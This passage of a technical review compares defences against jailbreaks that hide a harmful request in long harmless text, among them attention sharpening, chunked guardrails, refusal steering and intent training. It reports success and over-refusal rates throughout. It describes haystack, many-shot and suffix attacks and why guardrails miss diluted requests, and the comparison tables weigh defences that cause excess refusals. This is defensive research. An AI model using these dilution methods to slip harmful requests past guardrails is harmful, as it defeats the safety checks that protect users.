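A defence that knows where the request is can raise attention to it directly, without favouring other high-scoring text. Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, do this in a limited set of heads. To choose the heads, they measure how strongly each one prefers the request to the attacker's text:

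preference = (attention per request token − attention per attack token) ÷ attention per request token

They average this separately over failed and successful jailbreaks, then pick the heads whose two averages differ most. The paper gives the selection rule with opposite signs in two places, but its analysis makes clear that the aim is to find heads that attend more to the request when the model resists the jailbreak.

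For each new prompt, a language model first marks the words that state the user's main intention. The defence then amplifies attention to those words in the selected heads, by a factor of 5 in the main tests. It does so only for the first few tokens of the answer, where safety training has most of its effect, according to Qi and colleagues.

The published formula can't be exactly what the researchers ran, because it multiplies by 5 mask entries that are normally zero for every token the model is allowed to read, which leaves them unchanged. If the method instead multiplies the attention weights by 5, it would raise the request's share of attention in the 20,000-token example from 2% to about 9%.

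The reported effect on short jailbreaks is large. Li and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench with five kinds of attack. As scored by a judge model, the average success rate fell from 31.8% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 61.6% to 2.2% on Vicuna-13B. On 200 more varied jailbreak prompts, the rate for Vicuna fell less, from 32% to 10.5%.

On Llama-3-8B, one attack succeeded 96% of the time with no defence. The rate fell to 4% when Li and colleagues boosted attention to the request in the heads they had identified in Llama 2, and to 22% when they used randomly chosen heads instead. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the request and boosting attention to it, and the choice of heads mattered less.

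That is a problem for long prompts, where the main difficulty is finding the request. The model that marks the user's intention has to read the same long text, and it might mark a question about the surrounding article instead. If it does find the harmful request, a service could pass only those words to a guardrail, without changing any model's attention.

DETAM also made Llama-2-7B more likely to refuse some harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusals rose from 32.0% to 66.4%. On OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of the same kind, they fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. Two other defences did worse on both sets, but doubling refusals on XSTest is still a serious drawback. Accuracy on a test of following exact instructions fell by 2.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the scoring method.

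### Learning which heads to strengthen

Instead of locating the request, a defence can learn from examples which heads should count for more or less. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the model's own parameters fixed and train a small controller that rescales the output of 20% of the heads. For each selected head and each token of the prompt, it computes

scaling factor = exp[ln 5 × tanh(z)]

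where *z* is a learned function of the head's query at that token. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between one-fifth and 5. The controller learns from harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with the model's own answers. It learns which heads to change and how to change them at the same time.

The method changes how strongly everything a selected head has read influences later layers, which may then attend differently. It doesn't change how the selected head itself divides its attention, so a head that gives 2% of its attention to the request still does. The method could help against dilution by strengthening heads that still pick out the harmful request, but the researchers didn't measure whether it does.

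They tested five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on nine sets of harmful prompts, eight of jailbreaks and one of plain requests. The table shows averages across the models.

| Training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts answered | Over-refusal on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| 30 | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| 120 | 99.1% | 96.8% | 13.0% |

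Half of the training examples were harmless, so the larger gain in rejections required only 15 harmful prompts. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The defence increased the average time to generate an answer only slightly, from 197 to 202 milliseconds, because the controller works only while the model reads the prompt.

Six of the nine prompt types didn't appear in training. Five of those six use optimised strings of tokens, as did one of the attacks in training, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation. None of the nine hides a request in thousands of words of ordinary text.

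As with DETAM, the choice of heads made a modest difference. Scaling every head still gave a rejection rate of 92.3%. Replacing the changing factors with fixed ones lowered the rate much more, to 82.9%. The defence evidently depends on responding to the prompt, which could be a weakness in long inputs because the controller learned from the queries that short prompts produce, and long text changes those queries. Training on long examples might help, as longer reference examples did for the guardrail that Ronchetti tested.

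### Warning the model when attention is spread out

Pu and colleagues detect jailbreaks by measuring the entropy of the model's attention weights, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens. If a score based on this entropy passes a threshold, their defence adds a written warning for the model to look for harmful parts before it answers.

On Llama-2-7B, the attention-based defence reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 44.6% to 1.7%. A fixed safety reminder, which doesn't measure attention, reduced it to 3.4%. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 1.0% with the attention-based defence and 1.4% with the reminder. Nearly all of the benefit could therefore come from telling the model to be careful. Pu and colleagues didn't report how either defence affected ordinary answers, so the tests don't show whether the threshold prevents unnecessary warnings on harmless prompts.

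Attention entropy also depends on length. A long, harmless report gives a model more tokens to spread its attention over, so a threshold chosen on short prompts may not suit long ones. A warning is itself short, so filler can dilute it too. *Constitutional adapters* found that safety instructions lost their effect as padding grew, but steering the model's activations towards refusal at every token kept working.

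### Hiding the filler and amplifying the request

*LongGuard* tested how much guardrails gain from attending to the unsafe text. The researchers used the same six guardrails as in their study of the mechanism, with inputs of about 8,000, 16,000 and 33,000 words. In one experiment, they hid everything except the unsafe sample and the guardrail's template. In another, they left the whole input visible but multiplied the last token's attention to the sample by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the attention weights to add up to one. They made this change only in the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe sample.

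| Condition | Average unsafe recall |
| --- | --- |
| Whole input, unchanged | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe sample visible | 70.2% |
| Only an equal amount of filler visible | 24.0% |
| Attention to the sample × 2 in selected heads | 49.3% |
| Attention to the sample × 4 in selected heads | 51.6% |
| Attention to the sample × 8 in selected heads | 54.2% |

Amplifying attention in the same number of random heads changed recall by no more than 0.3 points, so the selected heads contribute to the label. But even the strongest amplification added only 6.4 points, while hiding the filler added 22.

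One might think that eight times a tiny share is still tiny. It isn't in these heads. At the longest length, their average share of attention on the unsafe sample ranged from 3% to 15%, depending on the guardrail. If *a* is the original share and *k* the multiplier, the new share is

k·a ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·a]

A multiplier of 8 raises attention shares of 3% and 15% to roughly 20% and 59%. The selected heads then attended to the sample quite strongly, but most of the missing recall still didn't come back.

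The gap more likely arose because the amplification changed so little of the model. It left 95% of the heads unchanged, and those heads continued to pass on information mainly from the filler. It also changed attention only at the last token. Information from the filler had already spread to other tokens in earlier layers, and the last token received it from them. Hiding the filler removed its influence through both routes, along with any problems caused by length.

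The gap therefore shows that correcting the last token's attention in a few good heads is not enough, but it doesn't prove that attention is unimportant. To find out what else is needed, researchers could block only the last token from attending to the filler, in every head. If recall rose to about 70%, the problem would lie in the heads that the amplification left out. If it barely rose, the problem would have arisen earlier, while the guardrail was processing the earlier tokens.

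Even without filler, the guardrails missed about 30% of the unsafe samples. Correcting attention perfectly might not lower the miss rate below that, since some samples are hard for these guardrails at any length.

Two results call for caution. The guardrails labelled 24% of inputs unsafe when they could attend only to filler, which is surprising because the researchers had screened that filler for anything a guardrail might flag. Information about the hidden sample may have leaked through the filler after it, or hiding most of an input may disturb a guardrail in other ways. Either effect could also have influenced the 70.2% figure. The starting recall of 47.8% is also higher than expected from the main test, where the same six guardrails averaged 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. The samples or the method of reading the labels must have differed, so comparisons within the experiment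 are safer than comparisons with the main test.

### Sharpening a guardrail's selective heads

The amplification experiment can't serve as a defence, because someone has to identify the unsafe words first. *LongGuard* instead sharpens attention in the selective heads. These heads already give the unsafe sample more weight per token than the filler, so lowering the temperature should increase the sample's share without anyone locating it. The method skips heads that give most of their weight to attention sinks, because sharpening them would mainly strengthen the sink.

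However, a head qualifies if it favours the sample over the filler on average, and sharpening can still fail if even a few filler tokens outscore the sample. The best settings are consistent with this limit. The table gives the six guardrails' average F1 score for some of the settings the researchers tried.

| Heads sharpened | Temperature | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
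| None | 1 | 82.7 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 84.1 | 68.6 | 49.9 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 84.3 | 71.9 | 51.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 |

Sharpening helped most on long inputs, but even the best setting recovered only about 38% of the loss between the shortest and longest inputs. A temperature of 0.1 was worse than 0.5 at every length, and on short inputs it was worse than no sharpening. On average, 0.5 remained the best temperature from 256 to 32,768 words, although the simple formula implies that longer inputs need lower temperatures. Stronger sharpening may have given too much weight to competing filler.

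The best setting differs between guardrails, and between prompts and model responses. The researchers therefore built a routing table for each guardrail. For each combination of input length and text type, the table stores the setting with the best F1 score on a development set. The candidates were no sharpening, or sharpening 1%, 5% or 10% of heads at one of four temperatures. The guardrail first runs on the input without sharpening. If it labels the input unsafe, that label stands. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting and runs the guardrail again with sharpened heads.

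The next table shows the results with routing for held-out samples and for prompts in the style of Shah and colleagues' haystack attack.

| Guardrail | F1 on LongGuard's benchmark | Unsafe recall on haystack prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 → 63.5 | 60.3% → 80.7% |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 48.4 → 75.0 | 35.2% → 53.0% |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 53.8 → 75.6 | 53.5% → 66.6% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8 → 82.1 | 75.7% → 80.6% |
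| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 80.3 → 83.3 | 92.5% → 95.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9 → 79.0 | 72.7% → 74.4% |
| Average | 64.9 → 76.4 | 65.0% → 75.2% |

The weaker guardrails gained most. With Llama Guard 3's higher recall, the earlier estimate of how many haystack requests get past both the guardrail and Llama-3.1-8B, which assumes that their failures are unrelated, falls from about 23% to

58.8% × (1 − 0.807) ≈ 11%

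The average gain of ten points on haystack prompts is larger than the 6.4 points from the amplification experiment, even though sharpening didn't use the request's location. The test prompts differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. But sharpening changes how the selected heads attend at every token, not just the last, so the larger gain fits the idea that much of the damage happens before the last token.

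Some of the improvement may have little to do with attention. The routing rule never overturns an "unsafe" label, so it shouldn't reduce false alarms. Yet the false alarm rate fell on two sets of long model responses, from 26.3% to 20.4% on one and from 24.9% to 15.8% on the other. This is probably because the researchers counted answers without a readable label as errors, and the second run produced readable labels where the first had not. NemotronGuard V3, which gave many unreadable answers on long inputs, was also among the guardrails that improved most.

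On the main benchmark, sharpening raised false alarms from 16.9% to 21.9% of safe samples. It also raised recall by about 18 points, judging from the published F1 scores and precision. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so most of the extra flags would be false alarms. If 10 of every 10,000 long inputs were harmful, a service would catch about two more of them and wrongly flag about 500 more harmless ones. The true number of false alarms could be lower, since some of the benchmark's safe samples come from tests designed to look harmful. The haystack test also showed gains in recall, but it contains no safe prompts and so can't measure false alarms.

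Routing would also take more computation in ordinary use than on the benchmark, where it used between 1.48 and 1.76 times as many tokens as a single run. More than half of the benchmark's inputs were unsafe, and many of those needed no second run. A service whose inputs are nearly all safe would run the guardrail twice on almost all of them, unless the table specified no sharpening for inputs of that length.

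### What a test on long prompts would need

No one seems to have tested the defences for chat models on a long, harmless text with one harmful request in it. The closest case is Hu and colleagues' short version of the many-shot attack, in which nearly all the text is harmful. The missing test would be easy to set up because the studies of attention sharpening, DETAM and AttentionSwitch all included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that harmless filler affected most in the haystack experiment. Researchers could repeat that experiment with each defence, and also place harmless requests in the same filler to check that the model still finds and answers them.

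Over-refusal needs to be tested separately on long documents. A court judgment, a crime novel or a security report may contain many passages that look harmful, and a user may have good reason to ask for a summary. A defence that draws the model's attention to these passages could make it refuse. The over-refusal tests for DETAM and AttentionSwitch used single short prompts, which can't reveal this problem.

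Testing AttentionSwitch on long prompts would also require a different judge. Obidov and colleagues scored answers with WildGuard, which agreed with a human annotator 97.2% of the time on their short prompts. In *LongGuard*'s main test, the same classifier missed almost every unsafe sample at 32,768 words.

Attackers who know about a defence are an even harder test. Hu and colleagues optimised suffixes against models with sharpened attention. These attacks succeeded 23% of the time on average at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 42% without sharpening. Most of the drop came from the more vulnerable models. The success rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. Obidov and colleagues tested AttentionSwitch against optimised suffixes and PAIR. The defended models rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models.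 Llama-3.1-8B improved least against PAIR, from 71.5% to 78.3%.

Both experiments let the attacker change the suffix or the wording of a short prompt, but not choose thousands of words of filler. *LongGuard*'s filler was neutral text, not selected to defeat the sharpening. The ten-token example suggests that a very small amount of text that outscores the request can take most of the attention that sharpening frees up, and a long prompt has far more room for such text.

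## Which defences avoid dilution in other ways?

A guardrail can avoid most dilution by reading a long input in short pieces, so that text elsewhere in the input can't draw attention away from the harmful request. In *LongGuard*'s tests, this recovered more of the lost detection than attention sharpening did, but also wrongly flagged more harmless text. Other defences push the model towards refusal at every token, make it name the request before answering, or check the answer instead of the prompt. There is much less evidence on how well these work with long harmless text.

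### Checking a long input in pieces

*LongGuard* calls its method chunked detection. The method cuts the input into pieces of equal length, and the guardrail checks each piece separately. If the guardrail labels any piece unsafe, the system flags the whole input.

When a guardrail checks each piece of an input separately, the harmful share of the text it checks depends on the length of the piece, not the length of the input. A 20-word request makes up 0.06% of a 32,768-word input, but about 4% of a 512-word piece and 31% of a 64-word piece. Adding filler creates more pieces without lowering the share in the piece that contains the request.

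The researchers tested pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words on the same six guardrails they had used for attention sharpening. They also used the same kind of routing, which here either chooses a piece size or skips the second run.

| Guardrail | F1 on LongGuard's benchmark | Unsafe recall on haystack prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 → 77.4 | 60.3% → 99.3% |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 48.4 → 79.6 | 35.2% → 67.7% |
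| NemotronGuard V3 8B | 53.8 → 82.8 | 53.5% → 70.0% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8 → 82.8 | 75.7% → 75.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 80.3 → 85.2 | 92.5% → 96.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9 → 84.4 | 72.7% → 78.4% |
| Average | 64.9 → 82.0 | 65.0% → 81.3% |

Sharpening raised the average F1 score to only 76.4. Chunking also removed most of the effect of length. Average F1 fell from 85.0 at 256 words to 79.4 at 32,768 words, compared with a fall from 82.7 to 40.2 without chunking. Chunking helped with other kinds of filler too, raising F1 from 47.0 to 71.0 in chatbot conversations and from 67.9 to 80.0 in source code.

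For Llama Guard 3, the change is dramatic. The earlier estimate of how many haystack requests get past both this guardrail and Llama-3.1-8B was 23% with no extra defence and 11% with sharpening. With chunking, it falls to

58.8% × (1 − 0.993) ≈ 0.4%

The estimate still assumes that the two systems' failures are unrelated.

Guardrails that were already robust gained almost nothing. Averaged over the paper's five tests, PolyGuard's score fell by 0.1 points and Qwen3Guard-Gen's rose by 1.8. PolyGuard's recall on haystack prompts didn't change, probably because its routing table skipped the second run for prompts of that length.

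With chunking, all six guardrails caught all 320 many-shot prompts. Nearly every piece of such a prompt contains harmful text, so a guardrail gets many chances to detect it. In a haystack prompt, the request sits in one piece, or in two if a boundary splits it. NemotronGuard V2 still missed about a third of the haystack prompts, so separating a request from most of its filler doesn't guarantee that a guardrail will detect it.

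The routed system processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single ordinary run for inputs of 256 words, and 2.94 times as many for inputs of 32,768 words, because it reads the whole input and then the pieces, and each piece needs its own copy of the guardrail's instructions. A service could skip the first run and use a single fixed setting with little loss of accuracy. That approach gave an average F1 of 80.4 and caught 80.4% of the haystack prompts.

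### Overlapping windows

*HaloGuard 1.0*, a guardrail released in July 2026, deals with requests that a boundary might cut in two. It reads a long input through overlapping windows, each starting a fixed number of tokens (the stride) after the previous one. One unsafe window is enough to flag the input. Any passage no longer than

overlap = window length − stride

fits completely inside at least one window. With 1,024-token windows and a stride of 512, that covers any request of up to 512 tokens, or about 380 words. The price is that the guardrail reads most of the text twice.

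The paper's worked example uses 4,096-token windows with a stride of 2,048, so a 10,000-token input takes four runs. Using 1,024-token windows would take 19 runs but dilute the request less, since a 20-word request makes up about 2.6% of a 1,024-token window and 0.7% of a 4,096-token one. HaloGuard was also trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so the larger window is well beyond the lengths it was trained on.

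*HaloGuard 1.0* reports results on seven public sets of prompts, but none for long inputs read through windows. It recommends the method mainly for background monitoring, because the extra runs would delay a live conversation. A service that followed this advice might not detect a diluted request until after the model had answered it.

### Why false alarms multiply

Every additional check is another chance to flag harmless text by mistake. If the guardrail wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of *n* pieces is

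1 − (1 − p)^n

A document of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. With an error rate of 1% per piece, the guardrail flags

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

of harmless documents. With an error rate of 0.1%, it flags about 6%. To flag only 1% of such documents, it could make a mistake on no more than about one piece in 6,400. The requirement gets stricter as inputs grow. A million tokens of text make about 1,465 pieces, and even an error rate of 0.1% would then flag 77% of harmless inputs.

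*LongGuard* measured how often chunking flagged safe samples in harmless filler. The table gives the averages for the six guardrails at 32,768 words, with a fixed piece size. The false alarm rate in the last row is calculated from the guardrails' safe recall in the main test.

| Piece size | Number of pieces | F1 | Safe samples flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1 | 75.5% |
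| 128 words | 256 | 77.4 | 57.7% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1 | 45.4% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5 | 34.9% |
| Whole input | 1 | 40.2 | About 16% |

F1 shows little of the difference between piece sizes because 58% of the benchmark's inputs are unsafe. Splitting inputs into 64-word pieces gives an F1 within two points of the best setting, even though it wrongly flags three-quarters of the safe inputs.

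Chunking doesn't cause all of these false alarms. The guardrails flagged 14.2% of safe samples even in a single short piece, since many of the samples come from tests designed to look harmful. If that rate also applies to the piece with the sample, an error rate of only about 0.4% on each of the other 63 pieces would produce the 34.9% in the table. Ordinary documents could easily trigger more false alarms than this screened filler.

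Across all lengths, routing raised false alarms from 16.9% to 29.4% of safe samples. Recall rose by about 30 percentage points, judging from the published F1 scores and precision. If 10 of every 10,000 long inputs to a service were harmful, chunking would catch about three more of them and wrongly flag about 1,250 more harmless inputs. For sharpening, the figures would be about two and 500.

A detector that looks accurate on artificial test data can fail badly on real conversations. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that reads signals inside Llama-3.1-8B. They moved a window over the user's messages and took the highest score. With three-message windows, the detector scored a random jailbreak conversation above a random artificial harmless one 98% of the time, but above a random real harmless one only 76% of the time.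 A threshold chosen on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones.

The formula predicts part of that failure, because the real conversations were longer and gave the detector more windows to misclassify. They also contained more emotional and sensitive material. The detector worked best on the real conversations with single-message windows, and Sheta and colleagues think it did worse with larger windows because harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the detector did little better than chance, and it worked best when given the whole conversation at once.

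A second, stronger classifier could reduce the false alarms by reviewing just the flagged pieces. If it confirmed one in ten of the mistaken flags, an error rate of 1% per piece would become 0.1%, and the share of 64-piece documents flagged by mistake would fall from 47% to 6%. The second classifier would also dismiss some correct flags, and it could not catch harmful pieces that the first one had missed.

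Separate checks can also miss harm that is visible only across several pieces.

### Pushing towards refusal at every token

*Constitutional adapters* (September 2026) compared safety instructions at the top of a prompt with interventions that act inside the model at every token. The simplest intervention, refusal steering, adds a refusal direction to the activations at an adjustable strength. Long filler can't dilute steering the way it dilutes an instruction, because steering applies to every token, including those the model writes.

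The paper's own defence is an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents showing an AI handling difficult situations well, based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. It also wrote a similar number based on a handbook about careful work, without the ethical content. The researchers trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first, which removed effects the two sets shared, such as their writing style. The training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

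The padding test used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The researchers put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 history of the horse before the harmful request and placed any safety instruction at the top. Without padding, the undefended model resisted about 44% of the attacks. A short safety instruction raised this by 20.5 percentage points, and a longer one that summarised the principles raised it by 43.2. Refusal steering raised it by 34.4, and the adapters raised it by 54 to 56, stopping nearly all the attacks.

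As the padding grew, the undefended model resisted 52.5% of attacks at 8,192 tokens, 45.9% at 32,768 and 35.9% at 65,536. The safety instructions helped less as the length increased, and eventually the model did worse with them than without them. Refusal steering and the adapters kept working at every length, although the paper shows these results only in a graph.

Diluted attention could explain why the instructions stopped helping, but not why they ended up doing harm. It is also an incomplete explanation for this model, because only eight of its 32 layers use ordinary softmax attention.

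Unlike a pure context-dilution jailbreak, the test wrapped every harmful request in a jailbreak template. It also always put the request after the padding, whereas requests in the haystack experiment were most successful at the start. A push at every token might well help when the request comes first too, but the paper didn't test that position, or filler on the same subject as the request.

The adapters make the model refuse many more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Qwen3.5-4B refused 5.0% with no defence, 10.3% with the short safety instruction and 15.1% with refusal steering. With the adapters, it refused about 24% on average, but this ranged from 12% to 40% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The adapters also lowered its score on a programming test from 45.8% to about 25%, while refusal steering lowered it by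 only about two points.

All of those prompts were short. Refusal steering doesn't have to find the harmful text, so it also pushes the model to refuse when the text is a harmless report. *Constitutional adapters* suggests changing the strength during use, so a service could keep it low for most people and raise it after a monitor flags a conversation. With long prompts, the monitor would also have to withstand dilution.

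### Restating the request

Another defence makes the model state the user's intent before it answers. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trains models to do this with a method called Intent-FT. The method starts with 100 harmful requests, each in a plain and a disguised version. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, receives both versions and writes out the intent behind the disguised one, followed by a safe response. The target model then learns to produce the same statement of intent and safe response from the disguised version alone.

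They added five harmless examples for every harmful one, and each of these also has a statement of the user's intent. The statements don't label a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could cause a needless refusal. When the model is in use, a marker at the end of the prompt makes it begin its response with the statement.

The table shows how often PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting a request, succeeded on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The middle column is for a related method that only prompts the model to analyse the user's intent.

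| Model | No defence | Prompted to analyse intent | Trained with Intent-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

An attack counts as successful only if the judge scores the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. On GPT-4.1 mini, the average score with Intent-FT was still 6.5, so answers scored below 10 averaged about 4. Over-refusal on XSTest fell for both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 mini, which is unusual for a safety defence.

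None of the five attacks in the main comparison hides a request in long harmless text. The method may still help, because it puts a plain statement of the request just before the answer. In an earlier experiment, GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule much less often after a long conversation if the user repeated the rule. But the model first has to find the request, and in a long document it might describe the user's intent as summarising an article.

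Finding the request may not be enough either, because naming the harmful goal helps most if the model already refuses such goals reliably. Fu and colleagues found that some newer models could identify a harmful goal in a long text and still not treat it as something to refuse. Yeo and colleagues gave intent statements from their trained models to models without that training. The statements greatly reduced successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 mini, but had a limited effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

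A service can also restate the request without any training by putting the user's goal after the long text, as Shah and colleagues recommend. They varied the goal's position relative to long filler, and the results support this placement for two small models. They didn't test a system that has to find a harmful request in a user's text and move it.

*Constitutional adapters* tested padded attacks that always put the harmful request last. This placement alone was not enough to protect the undefended model, which resisted only about a third of the attacks when the padding was longest. The jailbreak template may have cancelled the benefit of putting the request last.

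### Checking the answer

An output check examines the model's answer, so it doesn't need to find the request in the prompt. If the model fulfils a harmful request, its answer contains the harmful material, usually much more concentrated than in the prompt. A 20-word request might make up 0.1% of a 20,000-word prompt, while the 400-word answer to it might be harmful throughout, however much filler the prompt contains.

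The haystack experiment gives indirect evidence that screening a model's answers before release would work. It measured attack success by running the HarmBench classifier on the answers, so screening with the same classifier would have blocked every answer that counted as a success. This argument is partly circular, because harmful answers that the classifier missed aren't included in the success rate. The classifier was also given the original request, whereas a service would have only the long prompt.

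Many output guardrails take the prompt and the answer together, so a long prompt can still dilute the answer. With a 20,000-word prompt, a 400-word answer would be only about 2% of the combined input. Passing the answer alone avoids this, but some answers are hard to judge without the question.

Harmful content can also be diluted in a long answer. *LongGuard* placed two sets of model answers, neither used in its main benchmark, in up to about 16,000 words of Wikipedia text. The six guardrails averaged F1 scores of 51.8 and 53.6 on the two sets, and chunking raised these to 78.5 and 76.0. A service that checks long reports would therefore need to check them in pieces, which would again cause false alarms.

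The biggest drawback of checking answers is that the check comes late. Sheta and colleagues argue for stopping an attack before the model writes anything, because someone may see or copy a harmful answer before a later check removes it. An agent may also have run code or changed files by then. A service can hold back each answer until the check is complete, but users then wait longer, and the service still pays to generate the answers it blocks. On the other hand, *HaloGuard 1.0*, which checks only prompts, notes that a prompt can pass an input check and still lead to a harmful answer.

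False alarms also depend on the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that checks both prompts and answers. The system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how many false alarms came from checking the answers.

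### How the defences compare

No experiment has tested all these defences on the same long prompts, so the table compares their requirements and the available evidence without ranking them.

| Defence | Access needed | Extra cost | False alarms or over-refusal | Evidence on long inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail with chunking | The guardrail's labels | 1.4 to 2.9 times the tokens with routing | 16.9% → 29.4% of safe samples | Six guardrails, up to 32,768 words |
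| Guardrail with overlapping windows | The guardrail's labels | About twice the tokens if each window overlaps the last by half | Unknown for long inputs | None reported for HaloGuard |
| Refusal steering or adapters | The model's activations or weights | Little extra computation | XSTest refusals: 5% → 15% with steering, about 24% with adapters | One small model with jailbreak templates, up to 65,536 tokens |
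| Intent-first training | The ability to fine-tune the model | Training and slightly longer answers | Fell on XSTest for two models | None in the main tests |
| Request placed last | Control over the prompt's layout | Almost none | Unknown | Two small chat models with 20,000 tokens of filler |
| Output check | The model's answers | A guardrail run and a delay | 1.5% to 26% on two chemistry sets, for a system that also checks prompts | Indirect, from the judge in the haystack experiment |

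A company that uses another developer's model can usually add chunking, move the request and check the answers itself. Steering requires control over how the model runs, and intent-first training requires at least access to a fine-tuning service. Yeo and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service, but had to use ten harmless examples for every harmful one instead of five, so that OpenAI's automatic moderation would be less likely to flag their training data.
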